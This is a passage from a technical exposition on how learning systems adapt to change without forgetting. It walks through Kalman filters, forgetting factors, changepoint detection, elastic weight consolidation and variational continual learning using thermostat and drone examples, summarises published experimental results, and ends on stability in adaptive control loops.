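The gain applies equally to real changes and mistakes, because one observation is not enough to tell them apart. A controller that adapts quickly is also easily misled by a child playing with the buttons, a faulty sensor or someone who wants to change its behaviour. Duran-Martin found the same trade-off when fitting a curve to 300 observations from a process whose true parameters could jump. With process noise near zero, the model stayed close to its old parameters, while with high process noise it risked overreacting to noise in the observations. He writes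 that the ideal method would adjust the process noise as it runs.

The standard Kalman filter doesn't do this, because its variance equations contain no observations. Its gain and stated uncertainty are the same whether or not the feedback matches its predictions. Just after the household's preferred temperature drops to 19°C, the thermostat still has a standard deviation of 1°C around an estimate that is 4°C too high. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the noise distributions change at unknown times. It uses a neural network to detect those changes so that the filter can adapt.

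### Forgetting factors

Engineers can get a similar effect with a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of all earlier data at each update. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) describes the classical version, exponential forgetting. For the thermostat, the estimate after correction k is the value of θ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda^{k-i}(y_i-\theta)^2$$

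plus a term for the prior, which fades in the same way. The variance now follows 1/P′ = λ/P + 1/R, and the gain settles at 1 − λ. With λ at 0.75 the gain is 0.25, and a correction from ten corrections ago has about 6% of the weight of the newest one.

That gain is the same as with process noise of 1/3, because adding 1/3 to the thermostat's current variance of 1 gives 4/3, and so does dividing it by the forgetting factor of 0.75. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* (2024) shows more generally that forgetting methods of this kind are Kalman filters with particular choices of process noise. In its numerical example, a forgetting factor that varies over time improved estimates of the motion of a weight on a spring, which was disturbed by occasional collisions that the model left out.

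Dividing the variance by a forgetting factor and adding process noise have different effects when feedback is uneven. Suppose the thermostat learns a separate weekend temperature but applies forgetting to all its estimates at each update. After 20 weekday corrections in a row, the variance of the weekend temperature grows from 1 to about 315 with the forgetting factor, compared with 7.7 with process noise. With the forgetting factor, the next weekend correction then has a gain of about 0.99, so one mistaken press would replace nearly everything learned about weekends. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) describes this problem, called covariance windup, and proposes forgetting only in the directions about which new data provide information.

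Other methods change the belief directly. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a proposal to raise the prior to a power β below 1 whenever the system detects a new task. For a Gaussian, this keeps the mean and divides the variance by β. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) describes a method that keeps only the evidence from the last N tasks, partly because a model that sees the same data repeatedly becomes overconfident.

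An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process also pulls the mean back towards its original value. With a rate γ between 0 and 1, the prediction step becomes

$$m\to\gamma m+(1-\gamma)m_0,\qquad P\to\gamma^2P+(1-\gamma^2)P_0$$

where m₀ and P₀ are the mean and variance the system started with. Without feedback, the thermostat would gradually return to 20°C, and its variance would return to 4 instead of growing without limit. This is attractive when the original settings are the ones that engineers tested. The drawback is that satisfied occupants stop making corrections, so the thermostat would slowly abandon a temperature they like.

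### Detecting changepoints

Process noise and forgetting factors discount old data at every step, even when nothing has changed. A changepoint method tries to work out when a change happened and discards only the data from before it. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this by tracking the run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint. Their algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every possible run length, along with the probability that this run length is the true one. It also needs a hazard rate H, the assumed probability of a change at each step. When an observation arrives, the algorithm goes through five steps:

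1. For each run length, calculate how probable the observation is, given only the data in that run.
2. Multiply this by the run length's previous probability and by 1 − H. The result is the weight for the run continuing.
3. Multiply by H instead of 1 − H and add up the results for all run lengths. This total is the weight for a changepoint, which returns the run length to zero.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, update the estimate for each run, and start a new one from the original prior.
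5. Predict the next observation by averaging the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, so a practical version drops the very improbable ones. Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, on stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and on a century of mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length fell to zero where the signal changed abruptly, and the predictions became more uncertain immediately afterwards, as they should. Adams and MacKay did not measure error rates or compare the method with others, so these tests show only that it can work on real data.

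The thermostat example uses a hazard rate of 1% and, to keep the arithmetic short, compares only two explanations for the corrections to 19 that follow the 100 corrections to 23. Either nothing has changed, or the household's wish changed just before the first correction to 19 and the thermostat should start again from its original prior. The probability of a change is about 5% after one correction to 19, 21% after two, 59% after three and 98% after five. After five corrections, the new run's estimate is 19.2, so the thermostat has almost reached 19, although its gain was only about 1% before the change.

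A mistaken correction can do more damage here than in the Kalman filter. If someone accidentally enters 13°C after the 100 corrections to 23, the same calculation gives a 99% probability that the household's wish has changed, because the original prior covers a wide range of temperatures and gives 13 a far higher probability than the confident estimate of 23 does. The new run's estimate is 16.5, more than 6 degrees too low. Two further corrections to 23 reduce the probability of a change to 21%, but only if the software has kept the old run as an alternative. If it kept only the most probable explanation, it has lost the evidence from the 100 corrections.

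*ARCADE* (2025) applies changepoint detection to a robot controller that learns how the robot moves. A factor between 0 (full reset) and 1 (full retention) sets how much of its old belief the controller keeps after a suspected change. The controller also keeps several of the most probable histories of changes, in case the most probable one is wrong.

A reset also discards useful learning if the old conditions return, as they do for a thermostat every winter. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) notes that changepoint methods and Kalman filters can't readily reuse what they learned under earlier conditions. The paper's model keeps a growing set of regimes and can switch back to an old one. Outliers are a danger here too, since a single strange reading can lead such a model to create a regime that doesn't exist.

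### Limiting the influence of outliers

Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, prove that the influence of one bad observation on a standard Kalman filter has no upper limit. Their alternative, the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), gives less weight to surprising observations. One version multiplies the log-likelihood of an observation y by

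$$W^2=\frac{1}{1+(y-\hat{y})^2/c^2}$$

where ŷ is the prediction and c sets how large an error must be before the weight falls substantially. This is an example of generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the usual log-likelihood with another measure of fit. In practice, the filter divides the noise variance R by W² and otherwise updates as usual.

For the thermostat with a settled gain of 0.25, let c be 4°C. A correction 10 degrees off has an effective noise variance of 29 instead of 4, and it moves the estimate by 0.4 degrees instead of 2.5. From this starting point, no single correction can move the estimate by more than about 0.6 degrees. The filter adapts modestly more slowly to the change from 23 to 19, with five corrections closing 67% of the gap instead of 76%. The slowdown would be greater for a real change of 10 degrees, because the filter would initially treat it as a mistake.

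In one test, Duran-Martin and colleagues trained small neural networks on a stream of data in which they replaced 10% of the target values with random numbers between −50 and 50. Two versions of WoLF were the only methods both faster and more accurate than ordinary online gradient descent. In a separate tracking problem, WoLF ran as fast as a standard Kalman filter, while two earlier robust filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long. Duran-Martin and colleagues list several limitations, including that the noise variance must be known in advance and that WoLF is not robust to outliers in the true quantity being tracked, such as a sudden jump.

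### The BONE framework

Most of these methods differ in only a few design decisions. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, organise them in a framework called BONE. A designer first makes three modelling choices:

- A model of the measurements, such as a neural network that predicts an output from an input, with a measure of how well a prediction fits.
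- An auxiliary variable that describes what may have changed. It can be the run length, the probability of a change or the identity of the current regime. Some methods have none.
- A prior for the model's parameters, given the past data and the value of the auxiliary variable.

The two algorithmic choices are how to calculate the parameter posterior under each value of the auxiliary variable and how to weight those values. The first matters most for neural networks, which usually have to approximate the posterior. The second allows shortcuts, such as keeping only the most probable run length.

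The pseudocode is a loop over the possible values of the auxiliary variable. For each value, the program forms the prior, updates it with the latest observation, calculates a weight and predicts the next output. After the loop, it adds up the predictions in proportion to their weights. The methods above differ mainly in the auxiliary variable and the prior:

| Method | Auxiliary variable | Prior for the next observation |
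|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with a fixed θ | None | The last posterior |
| Kalman filter with θ as a random walk | None | The last posterior with a larger variance |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process | None, or a probability of change | Partway from the last posterior back to the original prior |
| Adams and MacKay's changepoint method | Run length | The current run's posterior, or the original prior after a change |

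Duran-Martin and colleagues used the framework to design a hybrid method for both gradual and abrupt change. The method calculates the probability that the current run is continuing. If that probability is above a threshold, the method moves the belief partway back towards the original prior, and the lower the probability, the further it moves. If the probability is below the threshold, it resets the belief completely.

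They compared the hybrid with three other methods: process noise, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that estimates the probability of change, and a changepoint method with full resets. In most comparisons the changepoint method kept only its most probable run length. One test used a small neural network to predict electricity demand an hour ahead from weather data, with 31,912 observations from 2017 to 2020. Demand changed around 7 March 2020, probably because of Covid restrictions. Process noise and the hybrid adapted fastest, and the hybrid had the lowest error over the whole period. Before the change, the changepoint method had been resetting about twice a day because of the daily cycle. Afterwards it detected no further changes, stopped resetting and adapted slowly.

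The result was similar for purely gradual change. When the true parameters of a classifier moved smoothly in a circle, the hybrid made the fewest errors and did much better than the changepoint method. Tracking more run lengths improved the changepoint method, but the hybrid still did better.

In another test, the parameters drifted slowly and also had a 1% chance of jumping at each step. The changepoint method was again the worst when it kept one run length, and the other three methods did about equally well. When it could keep more than three run lengths, its best settings beat the hybrid but used more memory. The hybrid's advantage therefore depends partly on how much memory the changepoint method is given, and the hybrid's designers ran the comparison themselves.

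A test with abrupt changes and many outliers confirmed the danger of false alarms. The standard changepoint method mistook outliers for changes and kept resetting. Until the first real change, after about 100 steps, it did worse than a model that assumed no change, though that model deteriorated badly afterwards. A changepoint method with WoLF's weighting reset less often, adapted to the real changes and had the lowest error in 30 runs.

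On a series of connected curves, the hybrid predicted best but detected far fewer changepoints than there were, while another method came close to the true number but predicted less well. An operator who wants a record of when conditions changed may therefore need a separate detector, even if the controller is adapting successfully.

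## Approximating the Bayesian update in a neural network

The thermostat in the examples above learns a single number, so a mean and a variance can describe its whole belief. A neural network has thousands to billions of weights, and no computer can store the exact posterior over them. Engineers store an approximation instead, and later updates cannot use any information it leaves out.

### Why the exact posterior does not fit in memory

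The posterior assigns a probability density to every possible setting of all the weights. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this density is always Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. A neural network's outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights, so its posterior has no such short formula. The prior and the full set of data determine the posterior, but a continual learner is supposed to work without storing all the data.

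A small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, has 79,400 weights, not counting biases. A table of the posterior that allowed only ten values for each weight would need 10⁷⁹⁴⁰⁰ entries. The posterior also has an enormous number of separate peaks. Reordering the hidden units, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so each good setting of the weights has about 10¹⁵⁸ equally good copies.

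A single Gaussian around one of these peaks is far smaller but still unwieldy. Its covariance matrix has 3.2 billion distinct entries and takes up about 13 gigabytes, while the network's weights take up a third of a megabyte. For a language model with 3 billion weights, the matrix would have 4.5 billion billion distinct entries. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) call full Bayesian inference computationally infeasible for models of that kind.

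Practical methods therefore choose a simpler family of distributions and, after each batch of data, look for the member of that family closest to the ideal result. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, write this as

$$q_t(\theta)=\text{proj}\big(q_{t-1}(\theta)\,p(\mathcal{D}_t\mid\theta)\big)$$

where q_t is the stored approximation after batch t, D_t is the new data and "proj" is the simplifying step. If the true posterior belongs to the chosen family, the step loses nothing. Otherwise it discards some information each time, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the errors may accumulate until the algorithm forgets old tasks.

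### Elastic weight consolidation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior at one of its peaks. Suppose that a network has learned task A and that θ* is the resulting setting of the weights. The slope at a peak is zero, so close to it the log posterior is approximately

$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A)\approx\text{constant}-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

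where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, which measures curvature. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights makes the old data much less probable, and the Gaussian is narrow.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this approximation into a training method called elastic weight consolidation. They started from Bayes' rule for two tasks, in which the log posterior after task B is the log-likelihood of B's data plus the log posterior after task A. The log-likelihood is what ordinary training already maximises. For the log posterior they substituted the Laplace approximation and kept only the diagonal of H, which leaves one number per weight. They estimated that number with the Fisher information,

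$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This is the average squared effect of a small change in weight i on the log-probability of the network's outputs. It requires only first derivatives, which training software calculates anyway. The network then learns task B by minimising

$$\ell_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

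where ℓ_B is the ordinary loss on task B and λ sets the strength of the penalty that follows it. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

Take two weights that both start at 0, with importances of 100 and 1. The new task pulls each of them towards 1 with unit curvature, which means that it adds ½(θ − 1)² to the loss. With λ at 1, the total for each weight is

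$$\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12F\theta^2$$

This is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + F). The important weight ends at about 0.01 and the unimportant one at 0.5. The fraction 1/(1 + F) is also the gain of a Gaussian update with prior variance 1/F and noise variance 1.

Penalizing both weights equally works worse. If both importances are 1, both weights move to 0.5 and the loss on the old task rises by 12.6, compared with 0.13 when the importances are correct. If both are 100, neither weight exceeds 0.01 and the network learns almost nothing new.

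Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In this test, called permuted MNIST, they created each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed random order. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks, and an equal penalty on all weights left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it remembered the earlier tasks and learned the new ones well. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the result in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, but the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

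Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games in turn, awarding up to 1 point per game for human-level play. With ordinary training, the total over ten games stayed below 1. With the penalty, the agent learned to play several games but scored lower than ten separate networks would have. A few weights reserved for each game and a program that inferred which game was on the screen also helped the agent.

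Engineers tune λ, which departs from Bayes' rule. If F measured the full curvature contributed by the old data, Bayes' rule would fix λ at 1, but the Atari agent used 400.

### What the importance estimates miss

To check the importance estimates, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on low-importance weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates contained useful information. But noise confined to weights estimated to have no effect on the output should have done no damage, and it did just as much as noise concentrated on low-importance weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident that some weights were unimportant.

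The Fisher information is averaged over a sample of old data, so a weight can also appear unimportant because nothing in the sample depends on it. If the sample for a coding agent contains only Python, weights that matter only for Rust get importances near zero, and later training can change them freely. If the sample contains no requests that the model should refuse, the penalty doesn't protect the model's safety training.

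Needing the original training data is a serious limitation for anyone who adapts a language model, because developers rarely release it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tests a workaround on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion weights. The method, LaLoRA, trains only the small matrices that low-rank adaptation adds to the model, and estimates importance only for the weights in those matrices. In place of the missing data, it uses three public sets of questions on science and common sense.

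Before training, LaLoRA runs a batch of questions from each set through the model and squares the gradients to get the importances. It then uses grade-school mathematics problems to train the add-on, with a penalty that pulls each add-on weight towards its starting value. The add-on has no effect at those starting values, so the penalty favours the original model's behaviour.

| Method | Accuracy on the old questions | Accuracy on mathematics |
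|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation without a penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, tuned for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, tuned for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, tuned for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, tuned for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

Tuned for retention, LaLoRA preserved 4 percentage points of accuracy on the old questions and lost 0.8 points in mathematics, less than the variation between the three training runs. The importances made a clear difference at these settings, because a penalty applied equally to all weights preserved slightly more but reduced accuracy in mathematics by 6.4 points. When the researchers tuned both methods for learning, however, the results were almost the same, so much of the benefit there came from pulling the weights back, regardless of their importance.

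Sliwa and colleagues used the same three question sets to estimate the importances and to measure forgetting. To partly check whether the protection extends beyond the questions used for estimation, they also estimated importance from one set at a time. For two of the sets, estimates from that set alone reduced forgetting on all three, although using all three sets worked best. The sets test fairly similar kinds of reasoning, so this is weak evidence about more distant abilities, such as programming. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish importances along with a model's weights, so that others can protect its abilities without seeing the training data.

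### Variational continual learning

Elastic weight consolidation measures the curvature at a single setting of the weights. Nguyen and colleagues' method, variational continual learning, adjusts a whole distribution during training. It gives each weight its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, independent of the others. For batch t, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\sum_n\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[\log p(y_n\mid\theta,x_n)\big]-\text{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big)$$

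The sum is high when weights drawn from the new distribution predict the new data well. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. For a single weight it equals

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})^2}{2\sigma_{t-1}^2}-\frac12$$

The part containing the means is again the elastic penalty, with an importance of 1/σ² taken from the previous batch. The remaining terms penalize changes in the standard deviation.

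In its simplest form, the training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a random number ε for each weight from a standard Gaussian and set the weight to μ + σε.
2. Run the network with these weights on the new data.
3. Calculate how the objective changes with each μ and σ, and adjust them to raise it.
4. After enough repetitions, save all the means and standard deviations as the prior for the next batch.

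Because Nguyen and colleagues expected errors to accumulate, they also tested a version with a coreset, a small sample of old data. This version trains on the coreset just before making predictions, which reduces forgetting of earlier tasks.

### Correlated weights and low-rank Kalman filters

Both methods treat the uncertainty of each weight as independent of the rest. A network with only two weights is enough to show the cost. Its output is θ₁ + θ₂, and each weight has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An observation of 2 arrives, with a noise variance of 0.01. Both means move to about 1, and the inverse of the covariance matrix becomes

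$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum now has a variance of 0.01, but the difference between the weights still has a variance of 2, because the observation contained no information about it. A method that keeps only the diagonal drops the two off-diagonal entries of 100. Each weight then has a variance of 1/101, and the difference appears almost as certain as the sum.

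Suppose new data indicate that θ₁ alone is 3, with the same noise. The full update moves θ₁ to 2.96 and θ₂ to −0.95, so their sum stays at 2.01. The diagonal update moves θ₁ only to 1.99, about halfway to 3, and leaves θ₂ at 1.00. Their sum rises to 2.99, so the network no longer fits the earlier data.

A Kalman filter keeps track of these correlations. Engineers apply it to a neural network by replacing the network, at each step, with a linear approximation around its current weights. This version is called the extended Kalman filter. If H now stands for the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Σ for the covariance after the prediction step, the update is

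$$K=\Sigma H^{\top}(H\Sigma H^{\top}+R)^{-1},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+K(y-\hat y)$$

The computation required for each step grows with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling the number of weights requires eight times as much computation per step (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023, *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks*). A diagonal filter's computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but the filter learns and adapts more slowly.

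Chang and colleagues' filter, LO-FI, is a compromise. It stores the inverse covariance as

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\Upsilon+WW^{\top}$$

where Υ is diagonal and W has one row per weight and a small number of columns, L. Each column describes a combination of weights about which past data were informative. In the example with two weights, a single column containing two 10s reproduces the full matrix after the first observation. For each new observation, LO-FI does the following:

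1. It adds process noise and, if the engineer chooses, shrinks the means slightly towards zero.
2. It predicts the output and calculates the derivatives H.
3. It appends these derivatives to W as new columns, scaled by the noise level.
4. It calculates the gain and moves the means.
5. It keeps the L most informative combinations in W and adds the diagonal part of the others to Υ.

The last step discards some correlations but keeps the evidence about each individual weight. The filter also has no learning rate to tune. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, it was more accurate for a given amount of computation than online gradient descent, diagonal filters and an online Laplace method. They were trying to predict the next observation in a changing environment and say that catastrophic forgetting was not a focus. Their results therefore support using correlations for fast adaptation but don't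 establish that the filter preserves old skills.

### Updating only the last layer

Engineers can make the update exact by restricting it to the network's last layer. The earlier layers, whose weights stay frozen, turn an input x into a list of features φ(x). The output is φ(x)ᵀw plus noise, where w contains the last layer's weights. Since this is linear in w, Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior lead to a Gaussian posterior with covariance S and mean m:

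$$S^{-1}=S_0^{-1}+\frac{\Phi^{\top}\Phi}{\sigma^2},\qquad m=S\left(S_0^{-1}m_0+\frac{\Phi^{\top}y}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here m₀ and S₀ describe the prior, σ² is the noise variance, and Φ has one row of features for each example. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) extend this result to a method that approximates the posterior one layer at a time. They also point out that choosing a sensible prior for a network's weights is hard because nobody can interpret what an individual weight does.

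Neural-Fly's wind coefficients play the role of w. In a classifier the noise isn't Gaussian, so even the last layer needs some approximation.

The approximations greatly reduce storage. The table shows how many numbers each method would keep between tasks for the digit network with 79,400 weights. The count for the last layer applies if all ten outputs have the same noise level and prior covariance.

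| Method | Numbers stored | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian | 3.2 billion | All peaks but one |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 159,000 | Correlations, and any curvature away from the peak |
| Variational continual learning | 159,000 | Correlations |
| Low-rank filter with ten columns | 953,000 | The less informative correlations |
| Last layer only | 6,050 | All learning in the earlier layers |

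The last-layer posterior is exact only if the earlier layers are correct. If they produce the same features for two situations that require different actions, the last layer cannot distinguish them, however much data it receives. Its variance will still shrink, and the controller will become more confident in a compromise between the two actions.

Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran a test in which protecting important weights helped much more when there were fewer features. They trained only a last layer, using features from a frozen image network, on 12 object-recognition tasks with changes in lighting, clutter and other conditions. With all 25,088 features, an online version of elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights, reached 88.2% accuracy and ordinary gradient descent reached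 88.0%. With a random 1,024 of the features, the figures were 75.7% and 62.3%.

Duran-Martin describes an intermediate option, a filter that tracks the last layer and a low-dimensional summary of the other weights. Lin and colleagues use another, putting a distribution over the add-on matrices of low-rank adaptation in language models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Training took about 1.2 times as long as usual, and the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better. But they adapted each model to a fixed dataset, so the result does not show how well such a posterior would work as the prior for a long series of updates.

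### Networks that become too certain to learn

After many updates, a network's weights can become as hard to move as the thermostat's estimate was after 100 corrections. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* describes this failure as "catastrophic remembering". It also derives the method with a limited memory mentioned earlier, which its authors call MESU. Like variational continual learning, MESU keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. It changes the mean by

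$$\Delta\mu=-\sigma^2\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}(\mu_0-\mu)$$

where C is the expected loss on the new data, μ₀ and σ₀ describe the original prior, and N is the number of past batches to remember. The variance σ² acts as a learning rate, so uncertain weights move further than certain ones. The other term gradually pulls the weight back towards its original prior. If N is infinite, this pull disappears, the variance falls towards zero and learning stops. With a finite N, the variance settles above zero.

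The researchers trained a network with 50 hidden units on 200 permuted MNIST tasks. On the recent tasks within its memory, MESU reached 91.37% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for online elastic weight consolidation. A Bayesian method without forgetting became so rigid that it reached only about 70% on new tasks. MESU also did not need a signal that the task had changed, which is a practical advantage because data from live use seldom include one. When the researchers split up several image-recognition tasks and mixed the pieces, elastic weight consolidation got much worse, while MESU remained accurate. MESU's main drawback is that it has to run the network several times with different random weights, which would take a lot of computation for a large model.

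Cottart and colleagues found a more extreme failure in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which suit small devices because their arithmetic requires little computation. The belief about each weight is a single probability. On a long stream of data, these probabilities approach 0 or 1, which Cottart and colleagues call posterior saturation. A saturated weight almost never changes sign, so the network stops learning. The network's uncertainty estimates also become useless, because every random draw from the posterior gives nearly the same network.

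They trained several methods on 1,000 permuted MNIST tasks and measured accuracy on the last five:

| Method | Type of weights | Accuracy after training on one task | Accuracy on the last five of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesBiNN, an earlier Bayesian method | Binary | 93.2% | 41.1% |
| BiMU, Cottart and colleagues' method | Binary | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| MESU | Real-valued | 96.1% | 91.7% |
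| Online elastic weight consolidation | Real-valued | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | Real-valued | 96.0% | 66.6% |

BiMU combines a pull towards the original prior with a step size that depends on the state of each weight. The pull accounts for only part of the improvement. In a shorter test with 100 tasks, BiMU with a memory so long that it forgot almost nothing still scored 83.7%, compared with 67.9% for BayesBiNN. The decline of ordinary gradient descent shows that a network can lose its ability to learn even without a Bayesian method.

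After the 1,000 tasks, the researchers tested whether each network's uncertainty distinguished digits from pictures of clothing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BayesBiNN scored 0.57 and BiMU 0.99. A controller with saturated weights would therefore have trouble both recognising unfamiliar situations and learning from them. The evidence for both remedies comes mostly from small networks, and the same research group developed MESU and BiMU.

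### Testing whether the posterior prevents forgetting

In principle, Bayesian continual learning lets a network remember old tasks without old data, as long as it carries its posterior forward. Kessler and colleagues found that variational continual learning barely outperformed ordinary training when all tasks shared one output layer. To test whether its crude approximation of the posterior was the cause, they repeated the process with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method samples from a posterior by treating the network's weights as the position of a moving particle. The slope of the log posterior steers the particle through the more probable regions. With enough computation, the samples come from the true posterior.

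The researchers used five toy tasks in which a network had to separate two classes of points on a plane. The network had two layers and a hidden size of 10. After each task, they drew samples from the posterior and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to them. This mixture, which can have several peaks, became the prior for the next task.

The network still forgot the earlier tasks, and did about as well as variational continual learning with a shared output layer. Variational continual learning did clearly better with a separate output layer for each task. Kessler and colleagues infer that the separate layers, rather than the posterior, preserved the old skills.

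When the researchers trained the same network on all five tasks together, its accuracy was 1.0. Suitable weights therefore existed, so misspecification cannot explain this failure, although it did explain the one in their example of one average for two periods. They also checked that the sampling had converged and that weights drawn from the mixture did as well on the current task as the original samples.

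They identify the mixture as the weak point because it assigned too little probability to regions of the weight space that mattered for the next task. A check on the current task can't reveal this gap. The prior that each task received was therefore not the exact posterior, so the experiment does not refute Bayes' rule. It shows that an approximation much richer than independent Gaussians can fail even in a tiny network, where the problem should be easiest.

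Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, had already questioned how much the posterior contributes. They distinguish prior-focused methods, which carry old evidence forward in an approximate posterior, from likelihood-focused methods, which store or recreate old data and train on them again. Variational continual learning with a coreset does both. Farquhar and Gal compared it with a version that used the same coreset but started each task from the original prior.

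Their main test was Split MNIST, in which a network learns the digits two at a time, with one output layer for all ten. The coreset contained 40 digits per task. The two versions did equally well, so the performance came entirely from the stored digits and not from the posterior. Without a coreset, variational continual learning gave unreliable uncertainty estimates, which after the first task no longer distinguished data the network had trained on from data it had never seen. A likelihood-focused method that trained an image generator on each old task was more accurate, and its uncertainty did distinguish the two.

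Whether the posterior helps depends on the test, however. On permuted MNIST, variational continual learning did well and stored examples alone did not, so the posterior helped. On Split MNIST with a separate output layer for each task, all the methods did well. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), a survey, accordingly separates task-incremental learning, in which the system knows which task each input belongs to, from class-incremental learning, in which it has to choose among all the classes it has learned. A deployed controller often has no label that identifies the current task, so it is closer to the class-incremental setting, which is harder.

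Later work has answered some of these criticisms. MESU and BiMU keep their uncertainty informative over long streams, which variational continual learning failed to do over five tasks. But neither was tested in the setting where Farquhar and Gal found that the posterior contributed nothing. Their tests used permuted digits, familiar classes in new conditions, or a separate output layer for each task.

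Other researchers have made progress in that setting by approximating something other than a distribution over weights. Function-space methods constrain the network's outputs on selected inputs and otherwise let the weights change freely. Kessler and colleagues' own method, ProtoCL, trains a network in the ordinary way to turn each image into a short list of numbers. It then applies exact Bayesian updates to the average list for each class. On Split MNIST with all ten digits as possible answers, variational continual learning scored 33.0%, or 53.0% with a coreset. A function-space method scored 92.9% and ProtoCL 93.7%.

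Both successful methods used 200 stored examples per task, so they do not achieve the original goal of learning without old data. Another method stored no examples and scored 85.5% by choosing among several output layers, but it scored only 43.7% on pictures of clothing. On a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, ProtoCL scored 24.0% and the function-space method 20.0%. Kessler and colleagues conclude that researchers should model how the data change from task to task instead of trying to carry forward a posterior over all the weights.

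For an operator, the choice between keeping a posterior and keeping stored examples is partly legal. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a hospital that may not want to keep patient data indefinitely, or may not be allowed to. Such an operator might have to rely on an approximate posterior, and would still need test data it was allowed to use to check which old abilities survived an update.

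## Keeping a physical controller stable while it learns

A drone's estimate of the wind changes how it flies, which changes its next measurement, whereas the digit networks in the tests above have no influence on which image comes next. Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that deals with feedback loops like the drone's. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field's history over seven decades.

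### How a good estimator and a good controller can fail together

Suppose a drone has to cancel a steady wind force of 1 newton. At each step it pushes back with a force equal to its current estimate of the wind force, measures the force that remains, and adds 80% of that to the estimate. If the measurements are up to date, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.96 and then 0.99 newtons, and the drone settles almost at once.

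If the measurements arrive two steps late, the first three all show a remainder of 1, because they were taken before the drone began to push back. The estimate climbs to 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, peaks at 2.56, then falls to −1.15, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, the loop is stable only if the gain is below about 0.62.

A gain of 0.8 is reasonable for clean measurements, and pushing back with the estimated force is the right action if the estimate is right. Combining them causes the fault because the estimator's model leaves out the delay, so the drone corrects the same error several times. Too high a gain makes the estimates noisy in a system that only makes predictions, but in a closed loop it can make the aircraft crash.

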